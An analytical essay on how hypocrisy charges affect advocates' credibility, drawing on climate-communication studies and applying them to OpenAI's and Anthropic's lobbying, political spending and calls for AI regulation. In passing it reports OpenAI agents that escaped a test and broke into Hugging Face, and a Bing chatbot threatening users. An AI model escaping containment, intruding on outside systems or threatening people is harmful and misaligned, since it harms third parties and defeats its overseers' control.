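A campaigner with a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy may still lose credibility with an audience. In 2016, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published two large online surveys on how a climate researcher's own energy use affects the researcher's credibility. Each participant read one of 18 short descriptions of a climate researcher who advised people to save energy, then rated the researcher's credibility on a scale from −1 to +1. When the researcher's home energy use came out in answer to an audience question, a researcher who used little energy scored 0.55 on average, and one who used a lot scored 0.00. Fewer than 30% of participants who found the researcher least credible intended to save energy at home, compared with nearly 90% of those who found the researcher most credible.

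Participants reacted more strongly to a researcher's energy use at home than to flights, although flying contributes much more to a typical researcher's footprint, according to Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*. Many people may excuse flying because they think the job requires it. Carbon offsets, which Gore bought, reduced the loss of trust but didn't eliminate it, according to Inverse's *There Are Two Kinds of Climate Change Hypocrisy That Need to Stop*. Attari said in Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) that she and her two colleagues needed to make strong efforts to shrink their own footprints.

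The practicability argument works best for personal advice, so it matters whether the effect extends to laws. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, tested this with 3,646 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone read about a talk by a distinguished climate researcher who recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When someone in the audience asked about his home, he either described a modest one with efficient appliances and green electricity, or admitted to a large one with high bills, inefficient appliances and no green electricity. About 300 people read each of the 12 versions.

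The researcher's average credibility was 0.51 with the modest home and 0.07 with the large one. Support for the policy was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when he had the large home. The exception was renewable energy, which was already popular. The gap there was 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

These two results differ greatly in size, and the drop in credibility probably overstates how much people came to doubt his science. Attari and colleagues measured credibility with six statements, two of which are about his conduct: that his behaviour is consistent with his advice, and that he has good reasons for it. If every participant had moved from agreeing to disagreeing with those two and changed nothing else, the score would have fallen by 0.33, compared with the observed fall of 0.44.

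In the same paper, 26 of the 34 participants who found the carbon tax's advocate least credible opposed the tax, while 69 of the 81 who found him most credible supported it. These figures don't establish that his credibility affected their views, because the study didn't randomly assign levels of trust, and participants stated their view of the policy before they rated him. Someone who already hates carbon taxes may well decide that a person who recommends one isn't credible. The 0.2-point difference doesn't have this problem, because the study randomly assigned which home participants read about.

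In a second experiment, with 1,772 participants, the researcher had reduced his carbon footprint to varying degrees. Even a partial reduction restored his credibility to roughly that of a researcher whose footprint had always been small. In one version he had gone from flying all over the world to flying twice a year. In another he had installed efficient light bulbs and adjusted his thermostat, but apparently still had the large house. Participants seem to have judged him more on his recent changes than on his past behavior.

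Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, asked whether an advocate could also be too good. Psychologists use the term "do-gooder derogation" for the tendency to resent people whose exemplary behaviour makes us feel worse about our own. Sparkman and Attari recruited 2,362 people and analysed responses from 2,204, excluding those that probably came from outside the United States. Participants read about Katherine Branner, either a leading scientist giving a talk or a neighbour, who recommended a renewable electricity plan that cost about 10% more than the standard one. In one version she never flew and ate no meat or cheese. In another she had signed up for the plan, flew less and ate less meat. In the third she ate a lot of meat, wasted energy and had only thought about signing up.

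| Branner's lifestyle | Credibility as expert (−1 to +1) | Credibility as neighbour (−1 to +1) | Interest in the plan, expert (1 to 5) | Interest in the plan, neighbour (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.57 | 2.87 |
| Somewhat sustainable | 0.56 | 0.59 | 3.08 | 3.05 |
| Highly sustainable | 0.57 | 0.56 | 2.97 | 2.95 |

An unsustainable lifestyle hurt the expert much more than the neighbour. The evidence that people resent do-gooders is weak. The highly sustainable Branner attracted slightly less interest than the moderately sustainable one, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.09). The results show that being highly rather than moderately sustainable gained her nothing with either audience.

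All of these experiments asked people to imagine a speaker and report their intentions. The participants were younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general, and nobody checked whether the effects lasted. However, Attari and colleagues cite work on real behaviour by Kraft-Todd and others, who found that people campaigning for household solar panels persuaded far more of their neighbours when they had installed panels themselves.

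### Hypocrites who admit it

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) propose that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal about their own behaviour, rather than for being inconsistent, weak-willed or knowingly doing wrong. A cheater who condemns cheating gives the impression that he doesn't cheat, and so gets credit for honesty he hasn't earned.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* summarises five online studies that tested this. In the first, 619 people read about misconduct such as doping on a track team or cheating in a take-home chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. In the second, condemning bad behaviour improved a character's reputation more than directly saying that he didn't do it. In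 the third, participants thought less of an illegal music downloader who condemned downloading than of one who falsely denied doing it.

The fourth study introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemn something and admit that they sometimes do it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the final study, however, participants did not forgive hypocrites who admitted to a different but equally serious failing.

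Jordan and her colleagues compared honest hypocrites with silent wrongdoers, not with people who behave well. Admitting the fault seems to remove the extra penalty for preaching but leave the penalty for the conduct itself. This may explain why the researchers in the climate experiments lost credibility even when they were honest, as Branner does after volunteering that she eats a lot of meat and should cut back. Jordan and her colleagues also studied how people judge someone's character, whereas Attari and Sparkman mostly asked whether people would trust someone's advice.

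On this theory, Amodei and Sam Altman should escape much of the anger that hypocrites usually attract, because neither hides that he is building AI. But their warnings might also signal that their own companies are unusually careful. If that turned out to be false, being open about building AI wouldn't spare them the anger, because they wouldn't have admitted that their companies were less careful than they seemed.

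### What an audience's doubts are evidence of

In the 2019 experiment, Attari and colleagues kept the case for a carbon tax the same in both versions and changed only the description of the researcher's house. Support therefore fell for a reason unrelated to whether a carbon tax reduces emissions at an acceptable cost.

This doesn't make the participants irrational, since they had little to go on besides the speaker's word. Sparkman and Attari also suggest that a speaker's inaction can make a danger seem less urgent. Similarly, people who see smoke coming into a room are less likely to treat it as an emergency if the others there sit still. But support for building nuclear power stations fell too, and it is hard to see how a speaker's electricity bill could bear on whether a country should build them.

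A charge of hypocrisy can also damage the speaker without reducing support for the cause. Niella, Navajas and Deroy (2025), in *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal*, ran two experiments with 962 Americans in total. In the second, participants read social media posts about politicians who harmed the environment, for example by using private jets. Some of these politicians had also advocated green principles, and participants found the same kind of conduct less acceptable from them, with an average rating of 2.83 against 3.49. Participants then divided an imaginary $100 between three charities, knowing that the researchers would actually carry out one participant's choice. Reading about hypocrisy made no detectable difference to how much they gave to environmental causes.

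The penalty was smaller among people who supported climate policies, so the people most offended were often already inclined to reject those policies. If the same is true of AI, opponents of regulation will find the charge against Amodei much more persuasive than supporters will, partly because of what each group already thought.

### Do people believe the AI companies?

Americans are worried about AI, and many want it to slow down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 55% thought slowing down would be good, while 13% thought it would be bad. In the same poll, 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*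 (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% held that view. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized its own poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

None of these figures measures whether people believe the companies' warnings. Someone might favour a slowdown because she believes Amodei's account of the danger, or because she doesn't trust him with the technology. The share of people who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, but a change that small could be sampling error, and news about OpenAI's escaped agents could also have contributed.

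Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) comes closest to separating the two. The political consultancy showed people Elon Musk's statement that AI is a fundamental risk to civilization and much more dangerous than nuclear warheads. The warning resonated with many of them, but a majority didn't trust Musk to manage the risk. These responses are consistent, since people can believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it to manage the danger. Musk is an unusually divisive figure, so the result may not hold for other executives.

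Gallup (2026) found Americans less likely than in past years to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. The trust question covers any business that uses AI, not only those that develop it. Some observers also see AI executives' warnings as a sales pitch. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argued that describing AI as dangerous suggests that only a few companies can build it safely, a message that appeals to investors but frightens customers.

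No one seems to have run an AI version of the Attari experiments. A researcher could show people the same warning attributed to an executive who has just released a model, to one who has delayed a release, or to an academic with no stake in the industry, then measure their trust in the speaker and their support for a particular law. Until then, the climate studies are the best guide available.

### Billions of emitters and a handful of developers

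The climate experiments may be a poor guide to AI in one respect, because everyone who took part in them emits carbon, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. Participants who read about a scientist's electricity bill had bills of their own. That gave them a reason to be lenient, but also a reason to resent someone who did better and made them feel guilty. Almost nobody who hears Altman warn about AI trains large models, so neither reason applies.

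The number of contributors matters even more for the practicability argument. If Gore never flew again, the effect on the climate would be too small to measure. If one of five equally productive frontier developers stopped, a fifth of the work would stop, at least until the others expanded. A company therefore can't use Gore's defence that one person's contribution is negligible, and has to argue instead that its rivals would make up the lost work.

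Slowing AI development would also require far fewer people to cooperate than cutting emissions. Gore could never have assembled everyone whose cooperation he needed, but the heads of the leading AI companies could meet in one room, and four of them said in September that they favoured slowing down. But in such a small group, a single refusal does more damage. Comparing these executives to passengers facing a train robber is also generous to them, because they helped create the danger.

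Beck distinguishes charges of hypocrisy about people's lifestyles from charges against those who hold power, and thinks that companies and governments can themselves be hypocrites. Justin Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, faced both kinds of charge. His opponents attacked him for using too many campaign planes, and McKibben, the activist with the plastic bags, accused him of promising action on the climate while supporting fossil fuel exports. Trudeau could have answered the complaint about planes much as Gore did, by pointing to Canada's size and the lack of alternatives. But he couldn't have told McKibben that his export policy showed how badly the system needed to change, because he was in charge of the policy. An engineer at OpenAI is closer to Trudeau as a plane passenger, and Altman is closer to Trudeau as a policymaker, although Altman answers to investors and can't write the rules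 for his competitors.

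## OpenAI, Anthropic and their lobbying: whether the companies mean it

Altman can't write the rules for his competitors, but OpenAI and Anthropic can both lobby the people who do. Their lobbying is better evidence of whether they want regulation than the fact that they build AI, because companies usually justify building it by pointing to competition. Anthropic can say that OpenAI would take its customers if it stopped training models, but not that this would happen if it supported a bill binding both companies. Competition therefore doesn't force either company to quietly weaken such a bill.

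An example with made-up numbers shows how private lobbying against a bill can be much stronger evidence of a company's insincerity than continuing to build AI. Suppose a listener is 50% confident that a company sincerely wants binding rules. She thinks there is a 90% chance that a sincere company would keep building anyway, since its rivals won't stop, and that an insincere one would certainly keep building. Learning that the company keeps building lowers her confidence only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.50), or 47%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a sincere company would privately try to weaken a serious bill, because it might think the bill badly drafted, and an 80% chance that an insincere one would. Learning of such lobbying lowers her confidence from 50% to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40), or 20%.

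The 20% is there because a company can want regulation and still oppose a particular bill. It helps to know what the company wanted instead, and what it did when it had a chance to ask for it. Support is also weaker evidence when the company risks little by giving it, as when it endorses a bill that is certain to pass or calls for a federal law that Congress probably won't pass. It is much easier to stop or weaken a federal law than to pass one, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* pointed out, because a bill has to get through both houses and avoid a veto. The strongest evidence is support for a specific bill that could still pass or fail and that would burden the company.

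### OpenAI's record

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI models and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. A month later, TIME published documents about OpenAI's dealings with the European Union, which was then drafting its AI Act. *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that the company lobbied to weaken the law while publicly calling for stronger guardrails.

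The draft Act put its strictest duties on "high risk" uses of AI. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not a high-risk system by itself. According to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), Microsoft and Google had taken a similar position. They wanted the burden to fall on companies that applied AI to a risky purpose rather than on those that built general-purpose systems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* reported that OpenAI won the argument about the high-risk category.

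This is weaker evidence of insincerity than it first appears. The paper came eight months before Altman's testimony, and OpenAI told TIME that EU policymakers had asked for its views. GPT-3 was also a much weaker model than the ones Altman later wanted to license. Altman's comments after the testimony are more awkward for OpenAI. Little more than a week later, Reuters reported him as saying that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act, though he took this back within days.

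In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed security requirements and legal liability on developers of the largest models. According to The Verge Today, it told the state legislature in a letter that the bill would hamper the industry's growth and global leadership. It also argued that rules of this kind should come from the federal government. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI opposed the bill openly, and someone who wants a national licensing agency can consistently oppose a state law. But if OpenAI opposed the bill because it preferred federal rules, it should have asked the federal government for comparably strict ones.

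In March 2025 OpenAI asked for a voluntary scheme in which companies that let the government's AI Safety Institute review their models would receive legal protections, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that part of the incentive should be not having to "go through the state stuff" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Two months later Altman told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing a model. He may have changed his mind since 2023, but OpenAI was now asking for much less regulation than it had then, even though models had become much more capable.

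### The super PAC

The political spending of OpenAI's leaders raises harder questions. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Leading the Future, the first large super PAC devoted to AI, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors in the company. It favoured light federal regulation, and an affiliate ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws. Leading the Future also spent about $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in a congressional primary in June 2026.

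In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI said that it had never donated to a super PAC, that it did not direct Leading the Future, and that Brockman and his wife Anna had given money in a personal capacity.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* found this account incomplete. Lehane had advised on setting up the group, along with others. In May, Nathan Leamer, who ran the affiliate, had told Transformer in a text message that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. He later said that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that Lehane had no current involvement. Leamer may have been counting Brockman's money as OpenAI's, which would be an understandable mistake, since Brockman is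 the company's president.

Many of OpenAI's employees objected to the donations. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that in June Brockman told them he felt terrible about the distraction the group had caused and had no plans to give more. The couple had given $25 million, half of what Leading the Future had said they would give. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credited the staff with the reversal. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, less than a hundredth of what the Brockmans had given to the other side. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the couple's political spending at $50 million, mostly for Republican campaigns.

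There may be no single answer to whether OpenAI sincerely wants regulation. The company asked for safety rules, its president funded opponents of the people writing them, and some of its researchers funded the other side. If a company can be sincere at all, its sincerity has to depend on what it does in its own name and with its own money. But a president's political giving shows where he would like the company's policy to go, and he has far more influence over that policy than a researcher does.

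### OpenAI's change of course in 2026

OpenAI's own position changed considerably in 2026. In the spring it supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees complained, it withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) then proposed a federal framework modelled on the states' frontier safety laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane called this strategy "reverse federalism", in which states converge on similar rules that Congress then adopts for the whole country.

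In August OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, the AI safety law that Newsom had signed a year earlier. The law required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI wanted it to also require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

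On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, connected the call to the incidents in which OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. In the announcement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) proposed common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", without mentioning that the company had initially fought it.

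The announcement doesn't name a federal bill. Lehane wrote that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress and that OpenAI expected to support legislation that materially raised safety standards. The announcement's endorsement of four California bills by number is more informative, although all four had already passed the legislature and needed only Newsom's signature. Three of them would put little direct burden on OpenAI. SB 813 creates a process for recognising independent assessors, AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves, and AB 1864 applies to companies that make synthetic DNA. OpenAI would have to comply with the fourth, SB 1119, which would require age checks, risk assessments and independent audits for companion chatbots used by children and teenagers.

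The August request is better evidence that OpenAI means it, because the company would have to comply with the law it asked for. OpenAI said stronger safeguards had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But it had already paid for some of what it wanted the law to require, so a mandate would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing.

Lehane said OpenAI changed its position on some of the bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. Staff pressure, bad publicity and an approaching election are also plausible explanations. Not all of them imply insincerity, but a company that changed course because of pressure might change back when the pressure stops. The strongest future evidence would be how OpenAI acts on a federal bill with a real chance of passing, especially if its lobbyists asked for a clause overriding stricter state laws.

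### Anthropic's record

In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support SB 1047 only if the legislature amended it. Its requested changes included removing the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. The legislature made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. This was lukewarm support, but Anthropic gave it before the legislature's final vote, when OpenAI opposed the bill and it could still have failed.

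A critic could say that Anthropic weakened the bill and then took credit for supporting what was left. Whether that is fair depends on what the amendments removed. Dropping the power to sue before any harm occurred might have improved the bill if such suits would have punished companies for honest disagreements about safety. But if the threat of those suits was what would have made companies careful, Anthropic removed the most important part. Its later support is some evidence for the kinder reading, because a company that wanted no law could have won the amendments and still opposed the bill, or said nothing.

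In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, again before the governor had signed it. Anthropic gave up less this time, because the bill's main requirement was to publish a safety framework and it had published one two years earlier. A company that asks for a law requiring what it already does may want to stop its rivals from doing less, or it may want credit for a sacrifice it isn't making.

Public First, a network of super PACs aligned with Anthropic, started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money not go towards elections. Such a donation can still help campaigns, because an organisation that receives money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns or leave more of the campaign fundraising to its partners.

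NDTV Profit reported that Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won. The winners included Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. About $15 million went to support Bores, who lost.

Anthropic's donations are good evidence that its leaders want legislators who favour stricter rules, although they don't show why. A company that didn't want regulation would be unlikely to make such donations, and if Anthropic had only wanted a reputation for responsibility, it could have got one for less money by issuing statements.

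### Critch's kinds of hypocrisy

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks critics of AI companies use the word "hypocrisy" for several things that they should treat differently. He starts with a lab that isn't hypocritical in any of these senses. It says nobody should be allowed to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person across most tasks) without regulation. Because there is no regulation, the lab doesn't build it.

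In what Critch calls reformative hypocrisy, a lab says that building AGI without regulation shouldn't be allowed, but openly builds it anyway while using its money and prominence to campaign for regulation. Critch thinks this might do more good than abstaining, because it puts some of a dangerous industry's resources toward reducing the danger. In erosive hypocrisy, the lab says the same thing, but builds AGI because it is allowed to and dismisses regulation as hopeless. The lab may be honest about this, but it weakens the norm it claims to believe in.

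A lab can be dishonestly hypocritical in two ways. It can condemn AGI while secretly building it, or it can build AGI openly and call for regulation while covertly trying to confuse and subvert the people who write the rules.

Several readers told Critch that the first kind wasn't hypocrisy. One compared it to advocating higher taxes without donating money to the government. Another said that players in a two-level game sometimes need to make opposite moves on each level, competing under the existing rules while trying to change them. Critch had already partly conceded the point, saying that the word's bad associations arguably made it the wrong one.

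The readers are right about a lab that thinks a rule would be good for everyone but doesn't think it's wrong to build in the meantime. Critch's imaginary lab is a harder case because it says that building without regulation shouldn't be allowed *at all*. That sounds like a judgement about the act itself. If so, the lab is doing something it considers wrong, and the comparison with taxes fails. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic goes that far in the positions described above. They say that there should be rules, and that some conduct should stop if it becomes too dangerous, so the readers' objection is a stronger defence of them than of Critch's lab.

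Critch also warns that a lab feigning opposition can pass for a reformative one for a long time. Both kinds of lab openly build AI and call for regulation, and they differ only in what they do when few people are watching. This is a second reason to study lobbying, and a reason to be wary of public endorsements, the part of lobbying that a dishonest lab would be happy to show.

On this evidence, Anthropic belongs with the reformative labs, or with the labs that Critch's readers would refuse to call hypocrites. It has backed specific bills before their outcome was known, including one that OpenAI opposed, and has helped fund the political side that wants stricter laws. A report that its lobbyists were privately fighting a bill it had praised would change this classification. Its request for amendments to SB 1047 doesn't count as private opposition, because Anthropic made it in a public letter.

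OpenAI is harder to classify because its position has changed. Its call for licensing in 2023, combined with its unpublished lobbying in Brussels, looks something like feigned opposition. But in 2024 and 2025 it mostly opposed strict rules openly, and a company that openly opposes a law isn't feigning anything, even if it said something different two years earlier. The best case that OpenAI was dishonest concerns Leading the Future. If Leamer's description was accurate, OpenAI was helping to fund a group that opposed a safety law's author while telling the public that it had no part in the group. But that case rests on one man's messages, which both organisations contradict.

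Since the summer of 2026 OpenAI has behaved more like a reformative lab. Critch also advises that when a period of dishonesty ends in an honest call for reform, people should reward the honest part. That seems sensible, since a company has little reason to support a law if it gets the same abuse for supporting it as for opposing it. The reward should probably wait for support that requires a greater sacrifice than endorsing bills already on the governor's desk.

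### Sacks, Clark and the charge of capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that people were right to be somewhat afraid of AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups. Clark replied that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and shown it the importance of a single federal standard, and he offered to work with Sacks on one. A week later Amodei added that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it.

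Vance had raised the same suspicion in Paris that February. He said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, people should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his warning in the same speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

People often accuse Anthropic of both hypocrisy and regulatory capture when it supports regulation, but the two charges can't both be true of the same rule. Hypocrisy would mean that Anthropic doesn't really want the rule, while capture would mean that it wants the rule very much because it expects to gain. Each charge could be true of a different rule, so critics need to specify which rule they mean. For example, a company might well want a mild federal law that overrode state laws but dread a strict one.

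| What a company might do | If it doesn't want the rule | If it wants the rule for gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spend heavily to get a bill passed | Surprising | Expected |
| Ask privately for a bill's main duties to be removed | Expected | Surprising, unless its rivals keep theirs |
| Ask to exempt small companies | Possible, as a way to narrow the bill | Surprising, if small companies are the threat |
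| Ask for a mild federal law in place of stricter state ones | Expected, if it means the state rules | Expected, if it means the federal one |

Anthropic's donations are evidence against the first charge but not the second. OpenAI's 2025 lobbying fits the first charge well if the rule in question is strict state regulation.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of how people with different motives come to support the same law. In 1983 he pointed out that both Baptists and bootleggers supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists thought drinking on Sunday was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable argument for the laws. The bootleggers sold alcohol illegally and made more money when their legal competitors were closed.

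In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI was dangerous, and his bootleggers were executives who hoped regulation would protect them from startups and open-source competitors. But opponents of a law can also be bootleggers. Andreessen's firm invests in startups, and he and his partner Ben Horowitz later gave $25 million each to Leading the Future.

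Yandle's story doesn't settle whether Sunday closing was a good law. That depended on whether it reduced drunkenness or only moved the drinking to barns, whatever the bootleggers wanted and however sincere the Baptists were. But the bootleggers' interest suggests where to look for defects. They wanted the bars closed and a sheriff who didn't search for illegal stills. An AI company in their position would want duties that were expensive for its rivals and easy for itself, enforced by an agency that rarely inspected anyone.

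A company can sincerely believe a regulation is needed and also stand to gain from it. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of an AI control company, told Fortune that OpenAI's proposed additions to SB 53 could create a "moat" protecting it from newer competitors, but that such protections might also be necessary. He said both could be true. It is probably right to assume the same mix of motives at Anthropic by default. When its leaders choose among rules they think would help, they have good reason to prefer the ones that suit the company.

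### Who would pay

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites the economist George Stigler's 1971 conclusion that an industry generally acquires its regulation and has it run for its own benefit. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise to influence a technical law, but the public won't, because each person loses only a little. Dickinson expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and prefers to rely on general law, such as liability for harm.

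Abiri thinks deregulation serves the companies better than regulation does, because they would rather be free than accountable. If asking for rules and resisting them both show self-interest, we can't distinguish a captured law from a good one by whether the companies would benefit, and the content of the law is a better guide.

SB 53 requires safety frameworks only from developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Thresholds like these greatly weaken Sacks's complaint about startups, at least as it applies to California's frontier safety legislation. Suppose complying costs any company $10 million a year. A startup with revenue of $50 million would have to spend 20% of it, which might well be fatal, but the startup is exempt. A company just above SB 53's threshold would spend 2% of its revenue, and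 one with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05%.

So if there is a moat, it protects the leaders from the companies just behind them. A developer with revenue of $450 million might even have a reason to stay small or sell itself to a larger one. Kimura's warning about "smaller upstarts" holds only if the requirements eventually apply to more companies, as Fortune assumed they would. Legislators do sometimes extend laws this way, so it is worth watching whether OpenAI or Anthropic ever asks them to. OpenAI says it wants national rules to cover only the handful of well-resourced labs building the most capable systems.

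Both sides of this argument have cited the burden on startups. In its 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI argued for fewer state requirements because large firms could absorb the costs and "early-stage teams often cannot". A year later, critics made nearly the same objection when OpenAI requested more requirements. The objection depends on whether the bill in question applies to early-stage teams.

A threshold doesn't rule out other kinds of capture. In 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what a captured policy would look like. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. The channel they mentioned most was agenda-setting, or influence over which problems politicians discuss. On this view, OpenAI's 2025 voluntary scheme looks more like capture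 than its 2026 request for mandatory rules does.

Companies might also capture a law by influencing the evidence behind it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by calling for more research. They note that AI companies produce and fund much of the research on AI, and that Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023.

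In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it than other commenters' did. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied significantly more research. But the study covers only written comments, and a company with access to officials may not need to put its best evidence in writing there.

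The same paper summarises work by Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. This bears on OpenAI's plan to develop industry standards with other labs. Lehane wrote that such standards would complement mandatory rules, not replace them, but a legislator short of time might just copy them. Tran and colleagues also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that establishing capture requires showing that a group's influence moved a rule away from the public interest, not only that the rule matches the group's preferences.

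By that standard, the charge against Anthropic remains unproved. Anthropic did influence SB 53, and the law suits it, but the change Amodei described was an exemption for small companies, which made the law less useful for keeping out competitors. A critic could still argue that Anthropic kept the law too weak, so that it required published frameworks when the public needed inspections. This complaint is more serious than Sacks's and opposite to it, because it faults Anthropic for weakening regulation rather than promoting it.

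### Confession or sales pitch

Lobbying can also help us judge a company's warnings about its own products. Courts often treat a statement that damages the speaker's own interests as more reliable, because people don't normally invent things that hurt them. A company that says its model is powerful enough to be dangerous seems to be making such a statement, but it is also promoting the model as powerful.

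A warning's content determines which of these it resembles. "AI could one day threaten humanity" is vague, concerns the future, and applies to the whole industry, so it carries little risk for the speaker and may impress investors. "Our models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face" describes a particular event and names the victim, so it invites lawsuits and may make customers worry about their own data. A company would be unwise to say this if it weren't true. The company may not deserve much credit for candour, though, because the victim could have revealed the break-in first.

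Even a specific admission can work as an advertisement, because a true statement can hurt a company with one audience and bring it business from another. A model that can defeat another company's security would interest anyone who buys security software. OpenAI disclosed the break-in less than a month before it announced that its next model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself.

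The warnings seem to have hurt the companies with voters more than they helped. In NBC's exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won re-election easily, attacked tech titans who "build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction". Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Intercept that the industry had underestimated how much people disliked AI systems that "will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". If the warnings were meant as advertising to the public, they worked very badly, though they may still have persuaded investors.

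A company's actions after it issues a warning are better evidence of its sincerity than the warning itself. A company using danger as an advertisement would want people to believe in the danger but be unable to measure it, since a measurement might show that the product was ordinary. It should therefore be unenthusiastic about independent assessors with access to its unreleased models. But OpenAI endorsed the bill that would create a system for approving such assessors, and has said that it wants the federal government to make their assessments compulsory. If its lobbyists later try to restrict what the assessors may see or publish, the advertising explanation will become much more likely.

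## Vance's reply to the AI companies: whether they must stop before asking for rules

JD Vance first reacted to the calls for a slowdown with suspicion. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, he told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it reminded him of a Trojan horse. The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* took him to mean that large firms hoped to gain an advantage over their competitors. But he also said the administration wanted to regulate AI intelligently, as Sunil (2026) reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), he called for Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China.

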